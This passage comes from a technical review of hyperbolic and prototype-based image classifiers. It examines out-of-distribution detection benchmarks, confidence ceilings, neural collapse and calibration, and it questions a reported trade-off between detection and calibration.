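Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues combined the contrastive loss with a nearest-neighbour score, both based on hyperbolic distance. Their method, HOD, uses neither class prototypes nor a class hierarchy. In 2024, it did better than nine existing methods on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged over Textures, Places365, SVHN and MNIST.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-10 AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100 FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-100 AUROC (%) |
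|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 24.3 | 93.0 | 53.7 | 82.4 |
| CIDER | 20.7 | 94.7 | 54.2 | 80.5 |
| NPOS | 22.5 | 93.8 | 49.8 | 83.4 |
| HOD | 15.8 | 97.8 | 28.5 | 89.4 |

NPOS trains with synthetic outliers in Euclidean space. HOD's lead over CIDER on CIFAR-100 comes largely from MNIST, where its FPR95 is 14.9% and CIDER's is 75.3%. CIDER does better on SVHN, with an FPR95 of 17.8% against HOD's 28.5%.

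The results on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, are harder to believe. HOD has the best averages, with an FPR95 of 31.8% and an AUROC of 89.4%, but they include a perfect result on OpenImage-O (an FPR95 of 0.0% and an AUROC of 100.0%), with no variation between runs. The other methods have FPR95s of at least 28.2% on OpenImage-O, and HOD's FPR95 ranges from 19.8% to 66.2% on the other four datasets. A perfect score on a varied collection of photographs suggests an artefact in how the images were prepared.

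With OpenImage-O excluded, HOD's average AUROC is 86.8%, compared with 88.1% for the nearest-neighbour score on an ordinary network. Its average FPR95 is 39.7%, about one point better than that of NPOS (own arithmetic). On the near-OOD datasets, HOD has a slightly lower FPR95 than the other methods but not the highest AUROC. Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues call the ImageNet-200 results more nuanced and suggest that the advantage may be larger with fewer classes.

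### Does the gain come from curvature, hierarchy or prototypes?

Balanced Hyperbolic Learning differs from an ordinary classifier in three ways. It computes logits from distances to fixed prototypes, it measures those distances in a curved space, and it arranges the prototypes according to a class hierarchy. Any of these could improve detection, and Kasarla and colleagues tried to separate them by comparing four networks on CIFAR-100 with five OOD scores:

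1. an ordinary Euclidean classifier;
2. a hyperbolic classifier without a hierarchy, which gives each class its own coordinate axis and puts the prototype on that axis at a norm of 0.95 (a one-hot prototype);
3. a hyperbolic classifier with prototypes arranged by the distortion loss alone;
4. the same with the balancing loss added.

The one-hot prototypes improved FPR95 for four of the five scores and AUROC for three. Adding the hierarchy and then the balancing improved the results further. Kasarla and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic space, hierarchy and balancing all contribute.

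But the comparison doesn't isolate these causes, because replacing the Euclidean classifier with one-hot hyperbolic prototypes introduces both curvature and fixed prototypes. The comparison lacks a control network with fixed one-hot prototypes in Euclidean space, trained with the same distance-based loss.

The step from one-hot prototypes to the hierarchy has a similar problem, because it changes the scale of the layout as well as adding a hierarchy, and scale directly affects the logits and MSP. One-hot prototypes at a norm of 0.95 have a hyperbolic radius of 3.7, and every two classes are 6.6 apart. In the hierarchical layout, the radius is a little over 2 and no two classes should be much more than 4 apart (own arithmetic). A fairer control would keep the prototypes at the same radius but shuffle the classes among the tree positions.

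#### Evidence on the hierarchy

Prototypes from Poincaré embeddings gave an AUROC of 83.48% with MSP, compared with 82.43% for the balanced layout, which has the least distortion. Because the Poincaré embeddings distort the CIFAR-100 hierarchy far more, this result suggests that detection does not depend on representing the hierarchy accurately. Hyperbolic entailment cones gave 81.92%, and all three are well above the Euclidean baseline of 77.05%. The balanced layout's clear advantage is in classification accuracy.

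HOD also shows that a hyperbolic network can detect OOD inputs well without being given a hierarchy. It improved detection on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have little hierarchy to exploit. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC of 89.4% nearly equals the best result that Kasarla and colleagues report on the same four far-OOD datasets, 89.45%, even though HOD used a smaller network. The training procedures differ too much for this to be a controlled comparison.

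The experiment with half of the CIFAR-100 classes remains the best evidence that the hierarchy helps. Even in that experiment, the baseline was a Euclidean network with neither prototypes nor a hierarchy.

#### Evidence on curvature

Kasarla and colleagues also varied the curvature −c, again with MSP on CIFAR-100:

| c | Accuracy (%) | Far-OOD FPR95 (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) | Near-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
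| 0.5 | 72.36 | 73.40 | 76.91 | 75.24 |
| 0.75 | 71.91 | 74.99 | 76.99 | 74.41 |
| 1 | 73.20 | 49.46 | 82.43 | 78.01 |
| 1.5 | 69.81 | 82.31 | 71.00 | 71.67 |
| 2 | 68.89 | 85.29 | 69.79 | 70.62 |

The hyperbolic network beats the Euclidean baseline (77.05% on far-OOD data and 77.48% on near-OOD data) only at c = 1. At c = 0.75, it loses this advantage and its FPR95 is 25 points higher than at c = 1, although accuracy changes by little more than one point.

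Such a sharp peak is surprising. Changing the curvature to −c is equivalent to multiplying every edge of the tree by √c and dividing γ by √c, provided that the prototypes are refitted (own derivation). At c = 0.75, the edges shrink by only 13%. If curvature helped by providing extra room, this small change should have a small effect. Perhaps the network kept prototypes fitted for c = 1, or some other setting was tuned for that value. The paper doesn't report whether the prototypes were refitted. Either way, this experiment is weak support for a general advantage of curvature.

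Another reason for caution is that Kasarla and colleagues computed the feature-based scores, including the nearest-neighbour score, from the ordinary feature vectors before the exponential map, having found no clear difference when they used the mapped ones. The gains for these scores therefore come from how hyperbolic training shaped the features rather than from measuring hyperbolic distances at test time.

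The clearest sign that the geometry itself matters comes from small embeddings. When Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues reduced the embedding from 64 dimensions to 16, 3 and 2 on CIFAR-10, HOD detected OOD inputs better than NPOS in the low-dimensional networks. This fits the argument that hyperbolic space has more room for separate classes. But NPOS also uses a different training method, which may explain some of the difference, and most image classifiers have more dimensions than they need.

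#### Evidence on prototypes and compactness training

Prototype training is the simplest explanation for these gains and fits the most results. In the paper by Kasarla and colleagues, all the hyperbolic prototype layouts beat the Euclidean baseline with MSP on far-OOD AUROC, while the clipped classifier, which is hyperbolic but has no prototypes, did worse than the baseline. CIDER and PALM, which train prototypes on a sphere without negative curvature or a hierarchy, also improve on ordinary networks.

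A direct comparison with these two methods used the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Far-OOD FPR95 (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) | Near-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean baseline | 47.95 | 83.29 | 78.45 |
| Balanced hyperbolic, 64 dimensions | 44.00 | 85.50 | 78.84 |
| CIDER | 43.24 | 86.18 | 75.43 |
| PALM | 38.27 | 87.76 | 78.96 |
| Balanced hyperbolic, 128 dimensions with projection head | 35.83 | 89.45 | 78.50 |

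The standard hyperbolic network is slightly worse than CIDER on far-OOD data. It outperforms CIDER and PALM only with 128-dimensional prototypes and an additional projection head (layers that map the features into the embedding space), which Kasarla and colleagues added to match the other two methods. Together, these changes raise AUROC by about 4 points, nearly twice the gain from replacing the Euclidean classifier with the standard hyperbolic one. The prototypes represent the hierarchy equally well in 64 and 128 dimensions, so the projection head probably matters more than their layout.

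HOD shows that explicit prototypes aren't necessary, since a contrastive loss can also produce compact classes. It doesn't compare its network with one trained with the same contrastive loss but with spherical or Euclidean distance. CIDER is similar, but it uses prototypes and a different loss.

#### Comparing geometries directly

To isolate the effect of curvature, an experiment has to change the geometry and keep the rest of the training the same. Fonio, Grosso and Bouchenak make this comparison in *Non-Euclidean Geometries for Prototype-Based Image Classification* (January 2026). They train learnable prototypes in Euclidean space, on a sphere, in the Poincaré ball and in the Lorentz model, which represents the same hyperbolic space as the Poincaré ball in different coordinates. In each case, the logit is the negative distance divided by a temperature, and the loss is cross-entropy.

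The Euclidean version uses the unsquared distance, as the hyperbolic ones do, so squaring can't be mistaken for an effect of curvature. The versions still differ in how they map features into the space, because each geometry needs its own mapping. Fonio and colleagues also warn that non-Euclidean classifiers are especially sensitive to the temperature, so a comparison at one shared temperature could favour one geometry by accident. They test accuracy, robustness to adversarial attacks and OOD detection, and report that their findings show limitations of the non-Euclidean spaces. These findings don't support a general advantage for hyperbolic classifiers. However, the prototypes involve no class hierarchy, so the findings leave open whether curvature helps when there is one.

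Settling that question would require training networks with the same hierarchy and fixed prototypes in both hyperbolic and Euclidean space. The ablation by Kasarla and colleagues includes no Euclidean network trained this way. They cite Zeng and colleagues (2023), who trained Euclidean networks to reproduce distances in a class tree and found that this made them more robust. Grossmann and Flo gave Euclidean and hyperbolic prototypes the same tree, but the advantage they found for hyperbolic space was in keeping related painting styles together. Neither result shows how much of the gain in OOD detection would remain without curvature.

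### Calibration in these studies

None of the OOD experiments described here includes an expected calibration error (ECE). Kasarla and colleagues report FPR95, AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, as do Guo and colleagues in their main experiments. Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues list only FPR95 and AUROC. Fonio and colleagues set out to compare only accuracy, robustness and OOD detection.

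Accuracy and AUROC aren't enough to work out the network's ECE. The balanced hyperbolic network classifies 73.4% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, so its average confidence would have to be about 73% for overconfidence and underconfidence to cancel out, but the paper doesn't report that average. Its histograms show that nearly all SVHN images receive an MSP below 0.5, but these images are OOD and don't count toward ECE.

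The temperature-scaled scores are the closest thing to calibration data in the paper. Temperature scaling raised the hyperbolic network's far-OOD AUROC with MSP from 82.43% to 83.02% and the Euclidean network's from 77.05% to 78.18%, so it slightly changed how both networks ranked the images. The paper doesn't report either temperature, but if Kasarla and colleagues chose them on held-out ID images, as is usual, a value above 1 would suggest overconfidence and a value below 1 underconfidence.

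## How distances become probabilities and where overconfidence arises

The OOD experiments do not measure calibration, but we can deduce some of it from the formulas. If the logits are negative unsquared distances, confidence has an upper limit that depends only on the spacing of the prototypes and the scale factor γ. A low γ can put this limit below the network's accuracy, which makes underconfidence unavoidable. At the γ that Kasarla and colleagues use, the limit is practically 1, so it does not prevent overconfidence. The network's confidence in its wrong answers then depends on training.

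### The ceiling on confidence

With logits $-\gamma\,d(e,\mu_k)$, any distance common to all prototypes cancels in the softmax, and the confidence in the predicted class k is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}\exp\bigl(-\gamma\,[\,d(e,\mu_j)-d(e,\mu_k)\,]\bigr)}$$

The triangle inequality caps each difference in the square brackets at the distance between the two prototypes, which gives

$$p_k \le \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}\exp\bigl(-\gamma\,d(\mu_j,\mu_k)\bigr)}$$

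An embedding exactly at its prototype reaches this limit. The limit is lower for a class with many close neighbours than for an isolated one.

The ceiling stays fixed only if the prototypes and γ are fixed. A network that learns its prototypes can raise the ceiling by moving them apart, and one that learns γ can raise it by increasing γ. Kasarla and colleagues fix both the prototypes and γ before training.

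### Three prototypes at radius 3

Take three prototypes in a hyperbolic plane, all at radius 3 and 120 degrees apart, with γ = 1. An embedding starts at the centre and moves outwards in the direction of one of them (own arithmetic):

| Radius of the embedding | Distance to its prototype | Distance to the other two | Difference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.757 | 1.757 | 0.743 |
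| 2 | 1 | 4.719 | 3.719 | 0.954 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.714 | 5.714 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.713 | 5.713 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 7 | 12.713 | 5.713 | 0.993 |

An embedding at radius 1 and one at radius 5 are both 2 away from their prototype, but the first gets a confidence of 0.743 and the second 0.993. As an embedding moves outward from the centre to its prototype, it gets closer to that prototype and farther from the other two, so its confidence rises. Past the prototype, all three distances grow by almost the same amount, which cancels in the softmax and leaves the confidence nearly unchanged. An OOD image embedded at radius 10 would therefore still get a confidence of 0.993, even though it would be 7 away from the nearest prototype, compared with 3 for the centre.

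The radial expansion from Li and colleagues explains the plateau, because the radius r is common to all prototypes and cancels. Written out with one more term, it is

$$d(e,\mu_k) = r + b_\xi(\mu_k) + \alpha_\xi(\mu_k)\,e^{-2r} + O(e^{-4r})$$

For a prototype at radius ρ, at an angle θ to the embedding, the coefficient is

$$\alpha = \left(\frac{\sinh\rho\,\sin\theta}{\cosh\rho-\sinh\rho\,\cos\theta}\right)^2$$

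In the example, the embedding's own prototype has Busemann term b = −3 and α = 0, and the other two each have b = 2.713 and α = 0.331. The difference between the distances is therefore about $5.713 + 0.331\,e^{-2r}$, and the last term is only 0.000015 at radius r = 5. The paper's bound guarantees this expansion only beyond the prototype's radius plus ln 4, here about 4.4, so the bound doesn't apply at radius 1.

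In a hyperbolic classifier, an embedding near the edge gives a confident prediction only if its direction also favours one class. Kasarla and colleagues give the common description, that the probabilities are nearly uniform for inputs near the centre and sharply peaked for inputs near the edge. This is right for an embedding that points at a prototype. But in the example, if the embedding points midway between two of the three prototypes, its confidence stays at 0.444 from radius 3 to the edge.

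### Heads with and without a ceiling

The final step that turns an embedding into logits is often called the head. The next table gives the confidence for six heads in the same three-class arrangement, calculated for this report. The columns show the embedding's distance from the centre, measured in the space each head uses.

| Head | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.6914 | 0.9783 | 0.9989 | 1.0000 | 1 |
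| Squared Euclidean distance | 0.9998 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic hyperplanes | 0.7037 | 0.9903 | 0.9998 | 1.0000 | 1 |
| Ideal prototypes | 0.7433 | 0.9934 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1 |
| Unsquared Euclidean distance | 0.7135 | 0.9890 | 0.9867 | 0.9836 | 0.9783 |
| Hyperbolic distance | 0.7434 | 0.9934 | 0.9934 | 0.9934 | 0.9934 |

The dot-product head has weight vectors of length 1, and the hyperplanes pass through the centre with normal vectors of length 0.5. These choices are arbitrary. Longer vectors or a larger γ would make confidence rise faster in any row, so the important difference between rows is whether confidence levels off.

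With a dot product or a squared Euclidean distance, the logit gap grows in proportion to the length of the embedding. With hyperbolic hyperplanes or ideal prototypes, it grows by about 2 for each unit of radius. In all four cases, moving an embedding outwards can bring the classifier's confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

Being hyperbolic is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a confidence ceiling, since the unsquared Euclidean distance has one and two of the hyperbolic heads do not. Curvature affects how much confidence falls as the embedding moves past its prototype. In flat space, confidence falls from 0.989 to 0.978 in the limit, because the distances to the other prototypes grow more slowly than the distance to its own. In hyperbolic space, it falls by about 0.000005.

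Clipping the features limits their radius but doesn't set a fixed upper bound on the hyperplane head's logits, because each logit also depends on the length of the normal vector, which the network learns.

Prototypes on a sphere do have a ceiling, because embeddings of length 1 can't move outwards at all. If K prototypes are maximally spread and the logits are cosine similarities divided by τ, it equals

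$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\left(-\frac{K}{(K-1)\,\tau}\right)}$$

For a hundred classes, the confidence is 0.027 at τ = 1 and 0.996 at τ = 0.1 (own derivation). The designer's choice of τ therefore determines whether the sphere limits confidence severely or hardly at all.

### The scale factor on CIFAR-100

The same is true of γ in a hyperbolic prototype classifier. In the CIFAR-100 hierarchy, each class has four siblings in its superclass, at a distance of 2, and 95 other classes at a distance of 4. If the prototypes reproduced these distances exactly, the ceiling would be

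$$\frac{1}{1+4e^{-2\gamma}+95e^{-4\gamma}}$$

A ceiling on confidence is also a floor under the cross-entropy loss in training (own arithmetic):

| γ | Highest possible confidence | Lowest possible training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.305 | 1.19 |
| 1.56 | 0.734 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.990 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.99999999 | 0.000000008 |

If a network with γ = 1 matched the 73.4% accuracy of the balanced hyperbolic network, no prediction could have a confidence above 30.5%. Its ECE would be at least 42.9%, all from underconfidence. At this accuracy, a network can be overconfident on average only if γ is above 1.56.

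At γ = 10, the value Kasarla and colleagues use, the highest probability the classifier can assign is so close to 1 that it can be as overconfident as an ordinary classifier.

The distances of 2 and 4 are idealised, because the prototypes don't fit the hierarchy perfectly and Kasarla and colleagues multiply them by 0.95 before training the network. If classes in different superclasses lie at right angles, this scaling shortens the distances to about 1.66 and 3.54 and lowers the ceiling at γ = 1 to about 0.22 (own estimate). At γ = 10, the ceiling remains indistinguishable from 1.

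γ also determines how close to a class boundary an image has to be before its confidence drops. Consider the path between two sibling prototypes, 2 units long, and ignore the other classes. At γ = 2, the confidence is below 95% on 74% of the path. At γ = 10, this is true of only 15% of it, in a narrow band around the middle. An image that lies just 0.2 past the midpoint on the wrong side already gets a confidence of 98% in the wrong class.

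A γ of 10 permits high confidence, but it doesn't prove that the network is overconfident. The network's average confidence also depends on where the test images lie, which the formula doesn't determine. If many of them lie near class boundaries, the network could still be well calibrated.

### Why training raises confidence

Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, making every logit gap larger always lowers the training loss, because the cross-entropy on a correctly classified image keeps falling as the network's confidence rises. Larger gaps eventually raise the loss on test images, because the network gets some of them wrong.

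Suppose a two-class network gives every image the same logit gap m and gets a share a of them right. The average loss is

$$a\ln(1+e^{-m}) + (1-a)\ln(1+e^{m})$$

which is lowest when the confidence $1/(1+e^{-m})$ equals a. With 75% of the test images right, the best gap on the test set is ln 3, or 1.10. With all the training images right, there is no best gap on the training set, and larger is always better. If training raises the gap from 1.10 to 5, the training loss falls from 0.29 to 0.007 while the test loss rises from 0.56 to 1.26. Confidence is then 99.3% and accuracy still 75%, so the ECE is 24.3%.

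This mechanism does not depend on distance or curvature, and it also operates in ordinary networks. A ceiling would stop it only if γ were low enough. With γ = 10 on CIFAR-100, the loss can still fall practically to zero.

#### What the radial theorems imply

Li and colleagues proved that, with ideal prototypes, training embeddings drift outward endlessly. This drift makes all of an embedding's logit gaps grow without limit, so its confidence approaches 1, but slowly. Late in training, 1 minus the confidence shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so halving it requires doubling the training time (own derivation from their equations).

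The theorems imply much less about confidence when the prototypes are inside the ball. An embedding may drift far outwards before it returns, but the ceiling on its confidence applies throughout. Li and colleagues simulated such paths with three prototypes at radius 1 in a hyperbolic plane. If the prototypes were evenly spaced and γ was 1, no embedding could have had a confidence above 0.75, however far out it went (own calculation).

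Embeddings with nearly the same confidence can drift in opposite directions. In the example with three prototypes at radius 3, an embedding far beyond its prototype drifts back inwards only if its direction is within about 0.16 degrees of the prototype's. If it is one degree off, it drifts outwards, but its confidence is 0.993 in both cases (own arithmetic from their drift formula). The radius of a trained embedding is therefore a poor guide to its confidence once it is past the prototypes.

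The theorems also describe only training images, so using them to explain overconfidence on unseen images requires an account of where the network maps those images in feature space.

### Neural collapse

One candidate is neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training data, a period that the review *Neural Collapse* (2022) calls the terminal phase of training. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes this phase in the usual way, with the training error at or near zero while the loss keeps decreasing.

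Four things happen together:

- The embeddings of each class contract towards their class mean.
- The class means spread out evenly.
- The weight vectors of the final layer line up with the class means.
- The network's decision reduces to choosing the nearest class mean.

An ordinary network with a linear head thus gradually becomes a distance-based classifier without being designed as one. Training with prototypes is meant to produce compact classes from the start.

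#### From collapse to overconfidence

If test images collapsed as completely as training images, each would lie on a class mean. A misclassified image would lie on the wrong class's mean, where it would be indistinguishable from a correctly classified image and so receive the same confidence.

In the idealised CIFAR-100 layout with γ = 10, every prediction would have a confidence of nearly 1. At 73.4% accuracy, the ECE would be 26.6%. Temperature scaling could lower the average confidence to 73.4%, but no temperature could separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

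Compact classes may contribute to both overconfidence and good OOD detection, because they could make misclassified ID images harder to recognise and OOD images easier to detect. *MahaVar* (2026), which builds a detector on neural collapse, uses the regular structure of the ID embeddings as a reference for recognising anomalous inputs.

#### How complete is the collapse?

Researchers usually measure the contraction by comparing the scatter within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the scatter between class means, $\Sigma_B$:

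$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\bigr)$$

Here † denotes a pseudoinverse, used in place of the inverse when a matrix has none. A value near zero means each class has shrunk almost to a point.

*Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) measured this on training data. After 1,000 epochs, the logarithm of the ratio was near −10 for every combination of network and dataset except VGG11 on CIFAR-10, where it was about −6. If these are natural logarithms, the ratios are about 0.00005 and 0.0025.

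Harder data and shorter training leave more scatter within classes. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a subsample of ImageNet. *MahaVar* notes that complete collapse takes prolonged training, although many architectures start to collapse earlier. Kasarla and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, so their networks had probably collapsed only partly.

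The larger difficulty is that the argument requires collapse on test images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that this does not happen. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on the training set but not on the test set. The paper describes a strong form of test collapse as extremely unlikely, and a weak form as possible in principle but not occurring in practice.

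A network that misclassifies some test images can't have moved every one of them to the mean of its true class. Overconfidence requires only that each test image lie close to some class mean, right or wrong, but this doesn't seem to happen fully either. Test embeddings remain scattered, and some lie between classes, where confidence is lower.

The figure of 26.6% is therefore an extreme case, not an estimate. Collapse on the training set probably still pushes test images somewhat away from class boundaries, and with γ = 10 a small shift is enough to give them high confidence. One way to measure how far they move would be to record the scatter of the test embeddings and the ECE of the same network at successive epochs, with the scale factor held fixed.

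The same paper found several settings in which more collapse on the training set was associated with worse test performance. Lower accuracy could also widen the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the finding is about performance and may not extend to calibration.

### A loss that penalises the edge

If embeddings near the edge are too confident, an obvious remedy is to penalise them for being there. Ghadimi Atigh, Keller-Ressel and Mettes (2021), in *Hyperbolic Busemann Learning with Ideal Prototypes*, do this for a classifier with ideal prototypes. For an embedding e whose true class has the prototype p, their loss is

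$$\ell(e,p) = b_p(e) - \varphi\,\ln\bigl(1-\lVert e\rVert^2\bigr), \qquad \varphi = s\,n$$

where n is the number of dimensions and s sets the strength of the penalty. The Busemann term $b_p(e)$ falls as the embedding approaches its prototype. The second term rises towards infinity at the edge and pulls the embedding back.

For an embedding that points straight at its prototype, the loss at hyperbolic radius r is

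$$-r + 2\varphi\ln\cosh(r/2)$$

The penalised loss is lowest where the embedding's Euclidean norm equals 1/φ (own derivation). Training therefore moves an embedding to a norm of 0.5 when φ = 2 and 0.67 when φ = 1.5. If φ is 1 or less, the loss has no such minimum, and the embedding moves towards the edge despite the penalty.

*A Theory of Hyperbolic Prototype Learning* (2020), which introduced the loss, justifies the form of the penalty by showing that in one dimension it matches cross-entropy. Ghadimi Atigh and colleagues prove that the loss is equivalent to logistic regression when n = 1 and φ = 1. But φ = 1 is also the largest value at which the penalty fails to stop the drift, so the version that matches cross-entropy also tends to keep sharpening its predictions.

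#### Does the penalty improve calibration?

The penalty is the same for all classes, so it never changes which class has the lowest loss. It would also cancel out of probabilities computed with a softmax over the negative losses. It can affect confidence only indirectly, by changing where training puts the embeddings.

That effect can be large. Suppose a training embedding has reached its final position in two dimensions, with s = 0.75. The softmax would give it a confidence of 0.90 with three evenly spaced prototypes, but 0.48 with ten (own arithmetic). The penalty prevents extreme confidence, but the level depends on the number of classes, their layout and φ, not on accuracy, so the result could be underconfident as easily as overconfident.

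Ghadimi Atigh and colleagues use "overconfidence" to mean closeness to the edge, and their ablation of the penalty measures accuracy. They trained a ResNet-32 for 1,110 epochs with different values of s:

| Dataset | No penalty | Best s | Accuracy at the best s | Accuracy at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 0.75 | 92.3% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.9% | 0.1 | 65.8% | 39.7% |

A moderate penalty clearly improves classification, especially with a hundred classes. Too strong a penalty squeezes the embeddings together near the centre, which makes the classes hard to tell apart.

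The loss also has a probabilistic interpretation, but only under certain conditions. Ghadimi Atigh and colleagues prove that, in four or more dimensions, it is the negative logarithm of a probability density (up to a constant) only if φ is greater than n − 2. The best setting for CIFAR-100, s = 0.1, violates this condition in every such dimension, and s = 0.75 violates it from eight dimensions up (this report's calculation). In those cases, the loss lacks this interpretation at the value of s that gives the best accuracy.

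In their plots of a two-dimensional network for CIFAR-10, ambiguous images lie closer to the centre, and without a penalty the embeddings cluster near the edge. This supports reading the radius as a rough sign of certainty. One would have to compare the average confidence at each value of s with the accuracies in the table to tell whether the penalty improves calibration or only lowers confidence.

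## The reported trade-off, examined premise by premise

*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, preprint, April 2026) compared a new classifier with ten established methods of estimating uncertainty. Some of those methods, including hyperbolic classifiers, detected OOD inputs better than the new one but had a higher ECE. Ray and Srivastava call this a "fundamental trade-off" and write that "methods with very high OOD separation often produce overconfident ID predictions".

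For the reported trade-off to hold, methods that are better at out-of-distribution detection would also have to be worse calibrated, and the miscalibration would have to be overconfidence. Calling the trade-off "fundamental" also suggests that calibration can't be repaired without losing some detection performance. The benchmark gives little support for any of these claims, and several of its published numbers are inconsistent with each other.

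### The benchmark

VOLTA, the new classifier, uses prototypes on a sphere. A frozen ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, turns each image into 512 features, and a small encoder maps these to an embedding of length 1. The logits are the cosine similarities between the embedding and learnable class prototypes, divided by a learned temperature τ. After training, temperature scaling on validation images adjusts the probabilities. The OOD score is MSP, computed with a separate temperature fixed at 0.1.

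Most of the ten baselines share a small network with four convolutional layers, trained from scratch on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. MC Dropout averages ten predictions made with random units switched off. SWAG averages ten networks whose weights it samples around the end of training, and ENN (epistemic neural network) averages over eight values of a random input. Taylor-Sensus penalises variance among the logits, and split conformal prediction outputs sets of classes. Four more are temperature scaling, the energy score, the Mahalanobis score and a hyperbolic prototype classifier. The tenth, a Gaussian mixture fitted to the features, appears in the text but not in the main table.

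The main experiment uses CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD. The values are means over three random seeds, ordered here by AUROC:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 0.871 | 0.0920 | 0.430 | 0.861 | 0.205 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.865 | 0.0450 | 0.452 | 0.856 | 0.210 |
| MC Dropout | 0.872 | 0.0185 | 0.421 | 0.842 | 0.245 |
| Taylor-Sensus | 0.886 | 0.0891 | 0.432 | 0.823 | 0.275 |
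| VOLTA | 0.877 | 0.0100 | 0.391 | 0.802 | 0.265 |
| Energy | 0.868 | 0.0412 | 0.438 | 0.802 | 0.290 |
| SWAG | 0.884 | 0.0935 | 0.395 | 0.798 | 0.310 |
| ENN | 0.869 | 0.0280 | 0.419 | 0.789 | 0.315 |
| Split conformal | 0.867 | 0.0345 | 0.440 | 0.780 | 0.320 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.870 | 0.0268 | 0.410 | 0.777 | 0.335 |

### Do detection and calibration error rise together?

The hyperbolic classifier fits the claim, with the highest AUROC and the second-highest ECE. But SWAG has the highest ECE and only the seventh-best AUROC, while MC Dropout has the third-best AUROC and the second-lowest ECE. Across the ten rows, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC is about 0.28 (own arithmetic). With so few rows, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 40% of the time.

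MC Dropout is the clearest counterexample. Its AUROC is 0.04 higher than VOLTA's, and its ECE is less than 0.01 worse. Ray and Srivastava dismiss it twice on the grounds that its ECE is above 0.04, but it is 0.0185 in both their table and their discussion section.

A second benchmark by the same first author shows no such relationship either. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used 50 CIFAR-100 classes without a close CIFAR-10 counterpart as OOD data. Among the methods with a reported ECE, an ensemble of five networks had the best AUROC (0.878), and its ECE was only 0.021. Evidential deep learning, which replaces the softmax with a distribution over class probabilities, had by far the worst ECE (0.194) and a below-average AUROC (0.795). Across the seven methods with both numbers, the rank correlation between AUROC and ECE is −0.04 (own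 calculation). Most of these results come from a single seed, so they are also weak evidence.

A method's calibration also varies a lot between datasets. Taylor-Sensus had an ECE of 0.089 on CIFAR-10 and 0.031 on CIFAR-100. The hyperbolic classifier had an ECE of 0.092 on CIFAR-10 but 0.0228 on features extracted from Tiny ImageNet, with 100 classes as ID. That was the lowest ECE of all the methods on those features, compared with 0.0257 for VOLTA.

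The Tiny ImageNet result counts against the idea that hyperbolic classifiers are always badly calibrated. It is weaker evidence against the trade-off, because no method detected the other 100 classes well. VOLTA's AUROC was 0.571, and SWAG, which Ray and Srivastava name as the best baseline, reached 0.560. A defender of the trade-off could argue that calibration was good because separation was poor.

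Earlier evidence on hyperbolic calibration was favourable too. In *Flattening the Parent Bias*, Weber, Zöngür and colleagues (2024) trained networks to label every pixel of street scenes, using a hyperbolic hyperplane classifier. They added up the probabilities of related classes, such as "person" and "rider", to get the probability of the parent class "human". Segmentation accuracy was on par with a Euclidean network, and the parent probabilities were surprisingly well calibrated, especially on harder scenes from outside the training domain. The study didn't cover the detection of unknown classes, so it doesn't test the trade-off directly.

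### Is the error overconfidence?

ECE has no sign, and Ray and Srivastava report neither average confidence nor a split into overconfidence and underconfidence. The table therefore does not show that the hyperbolic classifier is overconfident.

The NLL column gives some evidence for the opposite. If the whole ECE of 0.092 were overconfidence, the average confidence would be 0.963, compared with an accuracy of 0.871, and that gap would add at least 0.074 to the NLL. Perfect recalibration would then lower the NLL from 0.430 to 0.356 or less, well below VOLTA's 0.391, even though VOLTA is more accurate.

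If the ECE were all underconfidence, the average confidence would be 0.779. The gap between confidence and accuracy would add at least 0.028 to the NLL, so the recalibrated NLL would be at most 0.402, close to the temperature-scaled network's 0.410. Underconfidence seems the more natural reading, and the case for it is stronger for SWAG. If SWAG's ECE were all overconfidence, perfect recalibration would have to lower its NLL to 0.294 or less (all derived figures are my own arithmetic). SWAG also averages the predictions of several networks, which tends to lower confidence.

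This argument relies on the table being right, and the formula printed for the hyperbolic classifier gives a reason to doubt it. The logit of class k is

$$z_k = -\lVert \operatorname{proj}(z)\ominus\operatorname{proj}(p_k)\rVert^2$$

where proj is the exponential map into the Poincaré ball and ⊖ is Möbius subtraction, the inverse of Möbius addition. The length of a Möbius difference is tanh(d/2), where d is the hyperbolic distance, so it is always below 1 and every logit lies between −1 and 0. For ten classes, this caps the confidence at

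$$\frac{1}{1+9e^{-1}} \approx 0.232$$

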